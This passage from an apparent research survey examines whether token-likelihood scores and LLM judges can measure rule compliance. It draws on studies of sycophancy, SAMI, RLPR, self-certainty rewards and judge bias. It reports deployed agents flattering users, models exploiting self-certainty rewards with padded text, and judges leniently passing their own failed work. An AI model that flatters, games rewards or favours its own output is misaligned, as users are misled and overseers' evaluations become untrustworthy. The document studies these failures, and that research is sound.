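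This result is weak evidence about conversations in which the user has an opinion, because the test questions contained none. The training may also have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo expects stronger training to have a larger effect.

### Rules about manner in a deployed assistant

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper that appeared in September 2026, shows how often a deployed model can break a rule against flattery. The researchers audited 17,930 turns of conversation from a randomized trial of career reflection. The agent, based on GPT-4o, ran under different prompts in two studies. Two people labelled a sample of turns, and language models that agreed well with those labels coded the rest.

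| Behaviour | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Replies of one or two sentences | 24% (told only to be concise) | 72% (told to write one or two) |
| Turns with several questions at once | 39% (told to ask one) | 42% (no such rule) |
| Turns with praise or reassurance | 84% (told not to overdo it) | 52% (told not to be overly agreeable) |
| Turns that challenged the participant | 1.1% (no instruction) | 1.2% (told to challenge gently) |

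Models do not always follow rules that a program can easily check. The agent kept some of these rules, including the length cap in most replies, but broke others. It often asked several questions at once when told to ask one, and only 7% of sessions in the first study reached the required 15 responses from the participant.

Instructing the agent to challenge participants made almost no difference. Praise fell by 32 percentage points between the studies, but the prompt changed and so did the population, from students to a national sample, so either could explain the drop. The measure of praise was also broad, but the agent still gave substantive praise in about a third of its turns in the second study. The two human coders agreed less on challenges than on any other behaviour, although both found them rare.

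Nepal and colleagues did not measure token probabilities, but the agent's turns were samples from the model, so their frequencies roughly indicate how probable each kind of turn was. In the second study, turns with praise were about 43 times as common as turns with a challenge. Challenges would probably have had low likelihood scores, even though the prompt called for them.

The challenge rates also suggest how a rule-conditioned ratio can fail. If the instruction alone caused the rise from 1.1% to 1.2%, the log-ratio for producing any challenge would be only 0.09, so a turn that followed the instruction would score close to zero.

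### Comparing prompts with and without the opinion

An obvious remedy is to score the same response twice, with and without the user's opinion in the prompt:

opinion shift = log P(y | x, opinion) − log P(y | x)

Suppose the flattering response to the poem has a log-likelihood of −10 when the user calls the poem their best work and −12 when they don't. The shift is 2, so the remark makes that response about seven times more probable.

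The shift isolates the effect of the remark, but not all of that effect is sycophancy. Yao and colleagues also tested a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it: "One of the listed options is B." On one set of questions, this sentence moved the log-odds 50% to 100% as much as a professor's claim that B was correct. The model's tendency to repeat a word from the prompt can therefore account for a large part of the shift.

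A user's opinion can also be evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that the models adopted false claims from other sources as well as from the user. Credible sources swayed the models more than the user did, but an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The user's influence was about as strong when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that this influence doesn't depend on the user seeing the response.

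A small shift in token probability after a user suggests an answer may mean that the model resists suggestions from any source. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from credible sources much less often, in 27% of cases compared with 98%. In half of these tests, the suggested answer was correct and the model's initial answer was wrong. The study measured changes in answers, so the corresponding shifts in token probability are unknown.

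Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, propose a better control. They compare a model's estimates under three prompts, which contain no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the same opinion from the user. If the log-odds of an outcome were −2, −1 and 0.5 in the three cases, the total shift would be 2.5, and 1.5 of that would be specific to the user. They use probabilities that the model states in words, but a researcher could apply the same design to token probabilities. The choice of third party matters, because a credible expert might move the model more than the user does and make the user-specific part negative.

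The prompt without the opinion must also contain no other clues about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. If both prompts include the profile, its effect can cancel out of the comparison.

A researcher testing a rule against flattery would need to measure the opinion shift with and without it. If the remark about the poem raised the flattering response's log-likelihood by 2 without the rule and by 0.5 with it, the rule would have removed most of the remark's influence. None of the token-probability studies described here included such a rule.

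Even this design misses flattery that doesn't depend on what the user says. If a model praises every poem, the praise is equally probable with and without the user's remark, so the shift is zero. The agent that Nepal and colleagues audited behaved somewhat like this. It praised participants in 48% to 57% of turns when they had just explored an option, described a problem, revised a plan or given a minimal answer, and in 67% when they had just committed to something.

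Testing opposite opinions can reveal some of these fixed tendencies. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with 100% of users on one side of a question about cats and dogs and 95% on the other, so it mostly followed the user. On remote work, the figures were 100% and 10%, which suggests a fixed tendency to favor one side. Such a tendency can be correct, as with the shape of the Earth, where the model always agreed with one claim and never with its opposite. Deciding whether a tendency breaks the rule therefore still requires judging the responses independently.

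Comparing a trained model with its reference model also misses any sycophancy the two share, because it cancels out. Yao and colleagues found that, in the Tülu 3 family, the version fine-tuned on example answers gave up correct answers most readily when the user objected. DPO reduced this, but the model still gave in more often than the base model. With the fine-tuned version as the reference, the implicit reward would probably indicate that training discouraged giving in, even though the model still did it.

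## Training studies that raise the likelihood and check the result

Researchers can test a probability score by training a model to raise it and then checking the model's responses by other means. In most such studies, the responses improved at first, but with longer training the score often kept rising while the responses got worse. Most of this evidence comes from checking whether models correctly answered mathematics problems and similar questions. Only Fränken and colleagues had a judge check whether the trained model followed written principles.

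### What a training study can show

If training raises a score and compliance rises with it, the score probably carried some information about compliance, but perhaps not much. Suppose the score is higher for the compliant response in 60% of pairs. Over thousands of pairs its errors partly cancel, so training on it may well make a model more compliant. But using it to judge a single pair would give the wrong answer 40% of the time.

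Compliance can also rise because training stops a model from writing repetitive nonsense, as some base models do when prompted like an assistant. Almost any training that stops this will make these models follow more rules. Comparing training on the score with training on an uninformative reward, such as random numbers, helps rule out this explanation.

If the score rises and compliance falls, the score is a poor measure of compliance for the responses that training produced. Those responses may have been very rare before training, because training favors any response with a high score, including those whose scores are wrongly high. A score can therefore rank ordinary responses fairly well and still be a poor target for training.

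### How SAMI works

SAMI trains a model on comparisons between constitutions. A language model first writes principles and their opposites. For dialogue, one principle is to give detailed and insightful answers, and its opposite is to give vague and ambiguous ones. Another is to suggest alternatives to harmful requests, and its opposite is to answer every request regardless of ethics or law. Taking one principle from each pair gives four possible constitutions.

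For each user request, the training procedure has four steps:

1. Draw two constitutions at random.
2. Have the model write one response under each.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of both responses under both constitutions.
4. Adjust the model so that each response matches the constitution that produced it.

The third step gives a matrix with two rows and two columns. The values here are invented.

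| Constitution in the prompt | Response written under A | Response written under B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −45 |
| B | −43 | −42 |

The loss uses both the columns and the rows of this matrix. Each column compares the constitutions on one response. Constitution A gets a probability of 0.95 for the first response, and constitution B gets 0.95 for the second. Each row compares the responses under one constitution. The matching response gets 0.99 in the top row but only 0.73 in the bottom row.

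The loss is the average negative logarithm of these four probabilities, here 0.10. Guessing would give 0.69, and a perfect match would give 0.

The column comparisons are rule-conditioned ratios, which cancel much of the effect of ordinary wording. The row comparisons involve two different texts, so length and word frequency can still affect them. Fränken and colleagues expected the loss to favour longer responses, as DPO does, and the dialogue model's responses did get longer.

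The study used very little training. Each of the three rounds started from the original model and used responses written by the latest version. For the dialogue model, the rounds had two, four and six updates, with 128 examples per update.

The researchers also removed training responses that began with "I'm sorry", so that the model would not learn to evade requests. This filter came from their own judgment about good behaviour, not from the likelihoods.

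### What SAMI's win rates measure

After three rounds of training, GPT-4 judged which of two responses better fitted the principles. The table gives the share of comparisons that the SAMI-trained model won. Mistral-7B-Instruct is a version of Mistral-7B that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The ranges for summaries cover principles written by a weak model and by a strong one.

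| Test | Against the original model | Against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, requests for help | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B, potentially harmful requests | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 70–71% | 44–47% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, summaries | 62–63% | 65–68% |

Each figure comes from 250 requests, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The gains over the original models are too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the 54% against Mistral-7B-Instruct.

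GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses, so Fränken and colleagues corrected the dialogue results for length. They calculated one win rate for cases in which the trained model's response was longer than the original model's and another for the remaining cases, then averaged the two. Suppose 80% of the trained model's responses are longer and win 80% of the time, while the others win 50% of the time. The raw win rate is 74%, and the corrected one is 65%.

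The correction lowered the later win rates against the original model. It stops the longer group from dominating the average but doesn't remove the advantage of length within that group. The researchers didn't apply the correction to the summaries, because conciseness was one of the principles.

Some of the improvement has little to do with following principles. In one example, the original Mistral-7B summarised a post by repeating one sentence until it reached the length limit. The trained version wrote a normal summary, which a judge would prefer under almost any constitution.

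In other examples, the trained model used the language of its constitution. When asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, it introduced the recipe as "detailed and insightful", the exact words of the principle. When asked for pranks with a pen, it mentioned "the constitution" and then listed five ideas, but the first and last were identical. Such phrases raise the ratio, just as announcing a no-commas rule does even when the response then uses commas. Fränken and colleagues give only selected examples, so it is unclear how common this was.

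The third experiment used a wider range of principles. The researchers trained Llama-3-70B on summaries with 15 principles, such as using emojis or talking like a pirate, and held out five others, including being satirical, philosophical and motivational. Each constitution combined two principles or their opposites. The trained model beat the original in 60% of comparisons on the principles it had trained on and 63% on the held-out ones. When it reasoned about the principles first, it won 68% and 67%.

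The held-out results show that the model did more than memorise particular principles. Training may have strengthened a general link between an instruction and the behaviour it describes, as the researchers intended, or it may have made the summaries better overall. Judging the same summaries against an unrelated constitution would help separate these explanations, because summaries that were better overall would win there too.

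The estimates of mutual information rose during training, as expected, since training maximises them. How close they came to their maximum is harder to tell. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of constitutions compared. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for the two constitutions compared per request in training and 1.39 for the four in the evaluation lists. The estimate for potentially harmful requests was above both before training, at 1.91. Fränken and colleagues give no unit, but if the figures are in bits, the maximum for four constitutions is 2, and the untrained model's estimate was already close to it.

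Training for too long made the model lose knowledge and produce gibberish. The objective requires only that a response be easy to match with its constitution, not that it be readable. The usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model, didn't help in early tests.

### Scoring the principles before training

In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested likelihood scores before using them in training. They measured how much adding a principle to the prompt raised the likelihood of the reference answer on 1,000 reasoning problems. They took the positive principles from the editorial policies of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, where they work, and had a language model write the negative ones.

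A positive principle raised the answer's log-probability only slightly, by 0.123 bits per token for Gemma 3 1B and 0.058 bits for the 4B version. This is equivalent to lowering perplexity by 8.2% and 3.9%, respectively.

The researchers then checked whether positive principles raised the likelihood more than negative ones did. They also calculated how strongly each principle was associated with the reference text, using a score related to mutual information. The margin in the table is the average for positive principles minus the average for negative ones. The Sufficiency Index combines all three measures.

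| | 1B, first negatives | 1B, rewritten negatives | 4B, first negatives | 4B, rewritten negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in perplexity, positive principles | 8.2% | 8.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| AUROC, positive against negative | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Mutual-information margin | 2.42 | 6.44 | 2.06 | 6.50 |
| Sufficiency Index | 0.72 | 1.96 | 0.58 | 1.96 |

An AUROC of 0.07 means the negative principle raised the likelihood more in about 93% of pairs. Choosing the principle with the smaller likelihood gain would therefore have identified the good one far more often than choosing the one with the larger gain.

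The researchers then rewrote only the negative principles, so that they shared fewer words with the positive ones. The first set had mostly negated the positive principles and reused many of their words, with instructions such as "yield editorial control". The margin for the 1B model rose from 2.42 to 6.44, although the positive principles, the model and the reference answers were the same. Almost the entire rise in the index came from this margin. A high index therefore depends partly on how easy the negatives are to tell apart from the positives, and it isn't an absolute measure of how well a principle guides a model.

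The data also had little to do with the principles. Solutions to general reasoning problems mostly neither follow nor break a standard of journalism, so a score had little compliance to detect. Seneque and colleagues chose this mismatch to avoid shared vocabulary, and they expected the likelihood gain to be small. The mismatch explains a weak result better than a reversed one, because with no compliance to detect, the AUROC should have been near 0.5. Something else about the wording of the principles must have moved the likelihoods.

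They next trained Gemma 3 1B with each set of principles, using a SAMI-style loss and a reward for formatting reasoning and answers correctly. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Mutual-information bound | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| Trained with the high-index set | 0.094 | 50.2% | 20.5% |
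| Trained with the low-index set | 0.102 | 24.0% | 23.7% |

The two runs had almost equal bounds, but accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 12 points in one and fell by 14 in the other. Seneque and colleagues conclude that what the responses become associated with matters more than how strongly. This fits the theoretical point that mutual information can be high even when a model doesn't comply.

The comparison covers only one pair of short runs on a small model, and neither test measures compliance with editorial principles. TruthfulQA accepts "I have no comment" as a correct answer, and the better model gave that reply when asked what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, every model scored below the 25% that guessing would give.

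### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

A clearer test is possible when each question has a known answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. After the model writes its reasoning and an answer, the researchers replace that answer with the reference answer and average the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. They then subtract the same average computed without the reasoning, so the model earns little reward when the reference answer was easy to guess from the question.

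Averaging token probabilities is less sensitive to one unlikely word than multiplying them. Yu and colleagues compare probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is five times as large in the second case, while the average rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. A synonym in the reference answer can easily cause such a difference.

To check the reward, the researchers collected eight responses to each of 100 questions and had people label each response right or wrong. They then measured how well each score ranked the responses to the same question. A rule-based checker had an AUROC of 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, where it often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. A model trained to verify answers reached 0.92 and 0.69. The probability reward beat the trained verifier by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general questions,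 even when a model with half a billion parameters supplied the probabilities.

This is some of the best evidence that token probabilities can carry information about correctness. All responses to a question are scored on the same reference text, so differences in their length and vocabulary, a common problem, don't directly affect the score.

Training gave similar results. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.9% on seven benchmarks before training and 53.6% afterwards. Rewarding answers that a rule-based checker accepted gave 52.6%. The way of combining the probabilities mattered far more than this difference:

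| Reward | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Average token probability | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Average token probability, baseline not subtracted | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Likelihood of the whole reference answer | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Training on the likelihood of the whole answer made the model worse on both tests. Two scores based on the same token probabilities can therefore have opposite effects when used for training.

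The method is hard to transfer to rules. A request usually has many compliant responses, and a reward based on a single reference response would favour that response's content and wording. The reward also does not depend on the answer the model wrote, because the reference replaces it before scoring. If a model reasoned well but then broke a no-comma rule in its answer, its reward would not fall.

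### Higher likelihood without higher accuracy

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared several such rewards on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows Llama's results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks the most probable next token, while sampled accuracy is its accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

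| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability of the reference | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-likelihood of the reference | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

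Fine-tuning on the correct answers made them far more probable, but accuracy fell slightly. The fine-tuned model had to answer without reasoning, which explains much of the difference from the other methods.

On a second set of problems, by contrast, rewarding correct answers raised Qwen's greedy accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3%, while the perplexity of the reference answers rose from 13.1 to 34.9. Both can rise because perplexity heavily penalises very low probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer to each of two questions a probability of 0.1 before training, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.0001. Its expected accuracy rises from 10% to 45%, but its perplexity rises from 10 to about 105.

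This also explains the low sampled accuracy after training on log-likelihood. That reward discourages confident mistakes, so the model spreads some probability over every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. Greedy decoding almost eliminates the disadvantage.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues then used two datasets with long answers that no program can check, one of mathematical proofs and one of general instructions. Rewarding the probability of the whole reference answer failed because such probabilities are almost zero. At a perplexity of 3, a 300-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴³, so even a thousandfold increase would hardly change the reward. Using the logarithm avoids this problem because a thousandfold increase always adds 6.9 to the log-likelihood.

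Training on log-likelihood made the references more probable, but only as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. On the proofs, both methods lowered Llama's perplexity from 3.62 to 3.04. Meanwhile, the model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to nine, including formatting, so it had effectively stopped reasoning. In the original models, the reference tended to be more likely after shorter reasoning, which may be why the reasoning began to shrink. Penalising short reasoning prevented the shrinkage but made the results worse.

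It is unclear whether the trained models wrote better long answers, because the researchers measured only the likelihood of the reference answers. Written rules for tone or conduct are more like these long-answer tasks than like mathematics problems with a single answer.

### Rewarding a model's own certainty

Some methods need no reference at all. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model only for its self-certainty. At each position, self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal across the vocabulary, and the reward is the average over the response:

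self-certainty = average over positions of KL(uniform ‖ model's probabilities)

With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The formula doesn't include the rule or a correct answer, so it can help only if the model is more certain when it does what the researcher wants.

This assumption held for mathematics long enough for training to work. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems and compared using self-certainty as the reward with rewarding correct answers.

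| Test | Before training | Correct-answer reward | Self-certainty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.7% | 6.9% | 7.1% |

Random rewards caused training to collapse, so the improvement wasn't just an effect of extra training. But some of the improvement may come from learning to respond properly to a chat prompt. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, and before training, its answers to chat prompts were mostly repetitive nonsense.

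Zhao and colleagues describe the higher AlpacaEval win rates as better instruction-following. However, AlpacaEval measures overall preference, not compliance with rules.

They also compared a scorer that changes along with the model and one that stays fixed. With the fixed scorer, the model began to exploit the score after about 100 updates by adding a second problem, already solved, to the end of each answer. It could write this text with great certainty, which raised the average. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The changing scorer prevented this in their runs.

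### How longer training fails

A changing scorer seems only to delay the problem. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards based on the model's own outputs. Accuracy rose and then fell under almost every setting they tried. With the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

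One of the five rewards is majority voting, which gives a response 1 if its final answer matches the model's most common answer and 0 otherwise. This reward kept rising during training, but it agreed with the true answers less and less often.

The formula for the best model under a reward, which also underlies DPO, explains why. If the majority answer has probability p, one full round of optimisation raises it to:

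p × e^(1/β) / ( p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β at 1, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93 over three rounds. Real training moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right, so training makes the model more certain of the answer it already preferred. When the researchers trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's top answer changed between right and wrong for only three.

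The same process would do harm when a model usually breaks a rule, as the small models tested on IFEval did with the rule against commas. If 80% of a model's responses contain commas and training rewards the majority behaviour, that share rises to 92%, then 97%, then 99%.

He and colleagues also used the likelihood of the response as a reward. This reward multiplies the token probabilities, which favours short responses, and the model's answers became too brief. They suggest that averaging over length would probably reduce this bias. But when the same experiment used the average log-likelihood per token as a reward, the model filled its responses with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Training had made the length biases of the sum and the average much worse. Among the rewards tested, self-certainty and majority voting got worse most slowly.

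Programming tasks show a similar pattern. According to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), rewarding certainty gave a useful signal early in training. But between updates 10 and 100, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition increased at least 17-fold. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, responses were still about 5,300 tokens long.

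Performance appears to fall mainly because the model rewards itself for wrong answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on majority answers with and without the wrong ones. When the wrong answers were included, performance improved briefly and then fell sharply, after a steady decline in the accuracy of the majority answers. Training was stable when they were removed, but removing them required the true answers, which these methods are meant to do without.

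Errors can also spread between problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse under majority voting to coupling between problems, meaning that an update on one changes the model's answers to others. That fits a finding by He and colleagues that training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse. Coupling can also help. In one of their experiments, training on problems where the rewarded answer was usually wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. They chose those two from problems this kind of training was already known to correct, so the result shows only that such transfer is possible.

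He and colleagues think that rewards from outside the model are more promising for long training, because a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. A rule such as "do not flatter the user" needs a judge instead, and the model could learn to exploit the judge's errors too.

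## External judges and human ratings

An external judge reads both the rule and the response, so its rating can reflect information that a likelihood score cannot. GPT-5 catches most violations of rules that a program can check, but some small models mark nearly all of these violations as compliant. Judges often disagree with people about which of two close responses better follows a written principle. Judges also tend to overrate text to which language models assign high probability, so they share some errors with likelihood scores.

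### How a judge grades a response

In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge responses against constitutions of 10 or 12 principles, such as "Avoid anthropocentrism". GPT-4.1 scored each response separately on each principle, from 1 (completely violates) to 5 (completely conforms), and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as a violation.

Their method also has a model grade its own response on this scale and rewrite it if any score is below 3. In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family, and the model suggests going to a licensed dealer and checking local rules. It gives itself 4 for staying within its role as an AI but 2 for considering all cultural perspectives. The model writes in its critique that the answer ignores how attitudes to guns differ between communities.

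A likelihood score is a single number for the response given the whole constitution, and a rule affects it only by changing the probabilities the model assigns to words. A judge can instead consider one principle at a time, count required keywords, or reason about whether an exception applies.

*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) uses yes-or-no checks instead of a scale. A reasoning model explains why one response in a pair is better and extracts rules from its explanations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then decides whether a new response meets each rule, and the share of rules met becomes part of the training reward. A response that meets 15 of 20 rules scores 0.75, whether the rules it breaks are trivial or serious.

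During training, Wang and Xiong required responses to be concise as well as to follow the rule. A long response that followed the rule could therefore get a "no", which makes the answer a poorer measure of compliance.

They also repeated each check 100 times on 36 responses, randomly sampling the judge's answer each time. On average, the judge gave its more common answer about 83% of the time. When a judge answers without reasoning first, a researcher with access to its token probabilities could get the same information from one call.

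### Whether the judge uses the principle

A judge may pick the right response even if its choice depends little on the principle. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B, counting whichever answer, A or B, had the higher probability as its choice. They wrote 50 examples for ten principles, each with one response that the principle favoured and one that it didn't, and showed the judge each pair in both orders. The judge picked the intended response 90.0% of the time with the matching principle and 77.1% of the time with principles written for other examples.

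Kyrychenko and colleagues attribute the judge's 77% accuracy with a wrong principle mostly to overlap, because many principles also applied to questions written for other principles. Another explanation is that the intended responses were better in general, so the judge chose them whichever principle it was given. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge gained 40 percentage points with the right principle and 27 with a wrong one. If general quality explains all 27 points, about two-thirds of the judge's gain over guessing did not depend on the principle.

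Testing a judge with a principle that favours the worse response can distinguish between these explanations. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed people's choices between pairs of responses and had GPT-4o write principles to explain the reversed choices. A judge matched the reversed choices in 34% of 324 test pairs without these principles and in 61% with them. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing when given the same principles.

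GPT-4o therefore used the principles to some extent, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments still followed its usual preferences. The 61% figure understates how well a judge can follow a clear rule, because a short list of principles can't fully explain people's choices. On artificial data based on simple principles, such as preferring impolite answers, even GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the data more often when given a list of principles.

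General preference labels can't replace such tests. Kyrychenko and colleagues applied 185 principles to 1,800 conversations, and the judge's choices matched people's only 57.8% of the time on average. On the helpfulness data, the highest agreement was 68.5%, for the principle of simply choosing the better answer.

### Violations that judges miss

Rules that a program can check provide a clearer test of whether judges detect violations. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer the IFEval prompts, then had each model judge all the responses one rule at a time. The table shows five of the judges. The last two columns give the share of broken rules that each judge marked as followed.

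| Judge | Overall accuracy | Missed violations, other model families | Missed violations, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 89% | 61.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 36.6% | 35.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 18.5% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 14.9% | 21.9% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here because the responses broke only about one rule in ten. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right about 90% of the time, and Gemma 3 4B almost always answered "yes". The published figures imply a balanced accuracy, which weights compliant responses and violations equally, of about 51% for Gemma 3 4B, barely better than guessing, and about 88% for GPT-5.

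Most judges were more lenient towards their own responses, but on IFEval the difference was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges. GPT-5's rate for its own responses is based on only 32 violations, of which it missed 7. The bias was much stronger on programming problems, where GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failed solutions and about 2% of those from unrelated models.

A majority vote of five judges from different model families was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Voting can't correct an error that most of the judges share.

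### A preference for probable text

A preference for probable text would be one such shared error. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this preference in 33,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. For each judge, they calculated the difference in perplexity between the two responses, then measured how often the judge and the human raters chose a given response at each level of difference.

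Four of the six open models in the main test favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, as did all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. When the perplexity difference was the same, most judges treated their own responses and other models' responses alike. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference comes from familiarity, because a model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model.

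GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. Its perplexities were unavailable, so the study couldn't test whether familiarity was the cause. Length may also explain part of the pattern in the open models, since it affects both perplexity and judges' choices.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured whether a language model judge overrates probable text. They subtracted the human rating of each text from the judge's rating, then correlated the difference with the text's log-likelihood. A positive correlation indicates this bias. The texts came from two tasks, turning structured facts into sentences and correcting grammar.

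| Criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to text: fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Facts to text: relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Facts to text: coverage of the facts | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Facts to text: all criteria | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grammar correction: all criteria | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Coverage is the criterion closest to rule-following because it measures whether the text includes everything it should. The bias was stronger for coverage than for fluency, which is more about how natural the text sounds. Some of the bias may come from length. A sentence that omits a fact is shorter and therefore more probable, so a judge that overlooks omissions would overrate probable sentences even if familiar wording had no effect on its ratings.

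The bias can be partly corrected. Putting eight strongly biased examples in the prompt, with the correct human scores, reduced the overall correlation on the first task from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2.

Later studies suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

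*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the judged items and the severity of each judge. Changing only the stated author of a text still changed its score, which familiarity with the text can't explain. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognise its own output than to perplexity. On IFEval, however, self-preference disappeared among the lowest-perplexity responses.

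Earlier studies may also have exaggerated self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the judge's uncertainty. The questions a model answers wrongly are often hard for it, and it may misjudge any answer to them, not only its own. This weakens the evidence for self-preference more than the evidence that judges overrate probable text, because Ohi and colleagues measured that bias regardless of who wrote the text.

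Even a modest shared bias can distort the result when researchers use a judge to test a likelihood score. Suppose likelihood has no relation to compliance, and half of all responses comply. Among probable responses, the judge passes 90% of those that comply and 40% of those that don't. Among improbable responses, it passes 80% and 20%. Measured compliance would then be 65% for probable responses and 50% for improbable ones, although the true rate is 50% for both. This could affect results such as SAMI's win rates, which also came from a judge.

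### How often people agree

Human ratings have less of this bias, but people often disagree about whether a response followed a principle. Bell and colleagues had 50 people rate responses on the scale used in *Reflect*. The results below cover two constitutions, each named after a dataset of difficult prompts.

| Constitution | Average difference, two people | Average difference, judge and person | Agreement on violations, two people | Agreement on violations, judge and person |
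|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.94 points | 1.03 points | 85% | 89% |
| SafeRLHF | 1.09 points | 0.71 points | 80% | 81% |

The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But when violations are rare, agreement can be high by chance. Two raters who each marked a random 10% of responses as violations would agree 82% of the time.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people which of two responses better followed a list of principles, or whether the two were similar. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same question as a judge. One response in each pair came from a model trained to critique and revise its drafts. The other came either from the original model with the principles in its prompt or from a procedure that prompted the model to revise. The table compares each person's answers with the most common answer among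 the other raters, and the judge's answers with the most common human answer.

| Principles | People, original model | Judge, original model | People, prompted revision | Judge, prompted revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75.0% | 96.6% | 65.6% | 60.7% |
| Medical | 79.7% | 89.5% | 65.1% | 55.6% |
| Financial | 61.2% | 100.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Legal | 77.3% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 60.0% |

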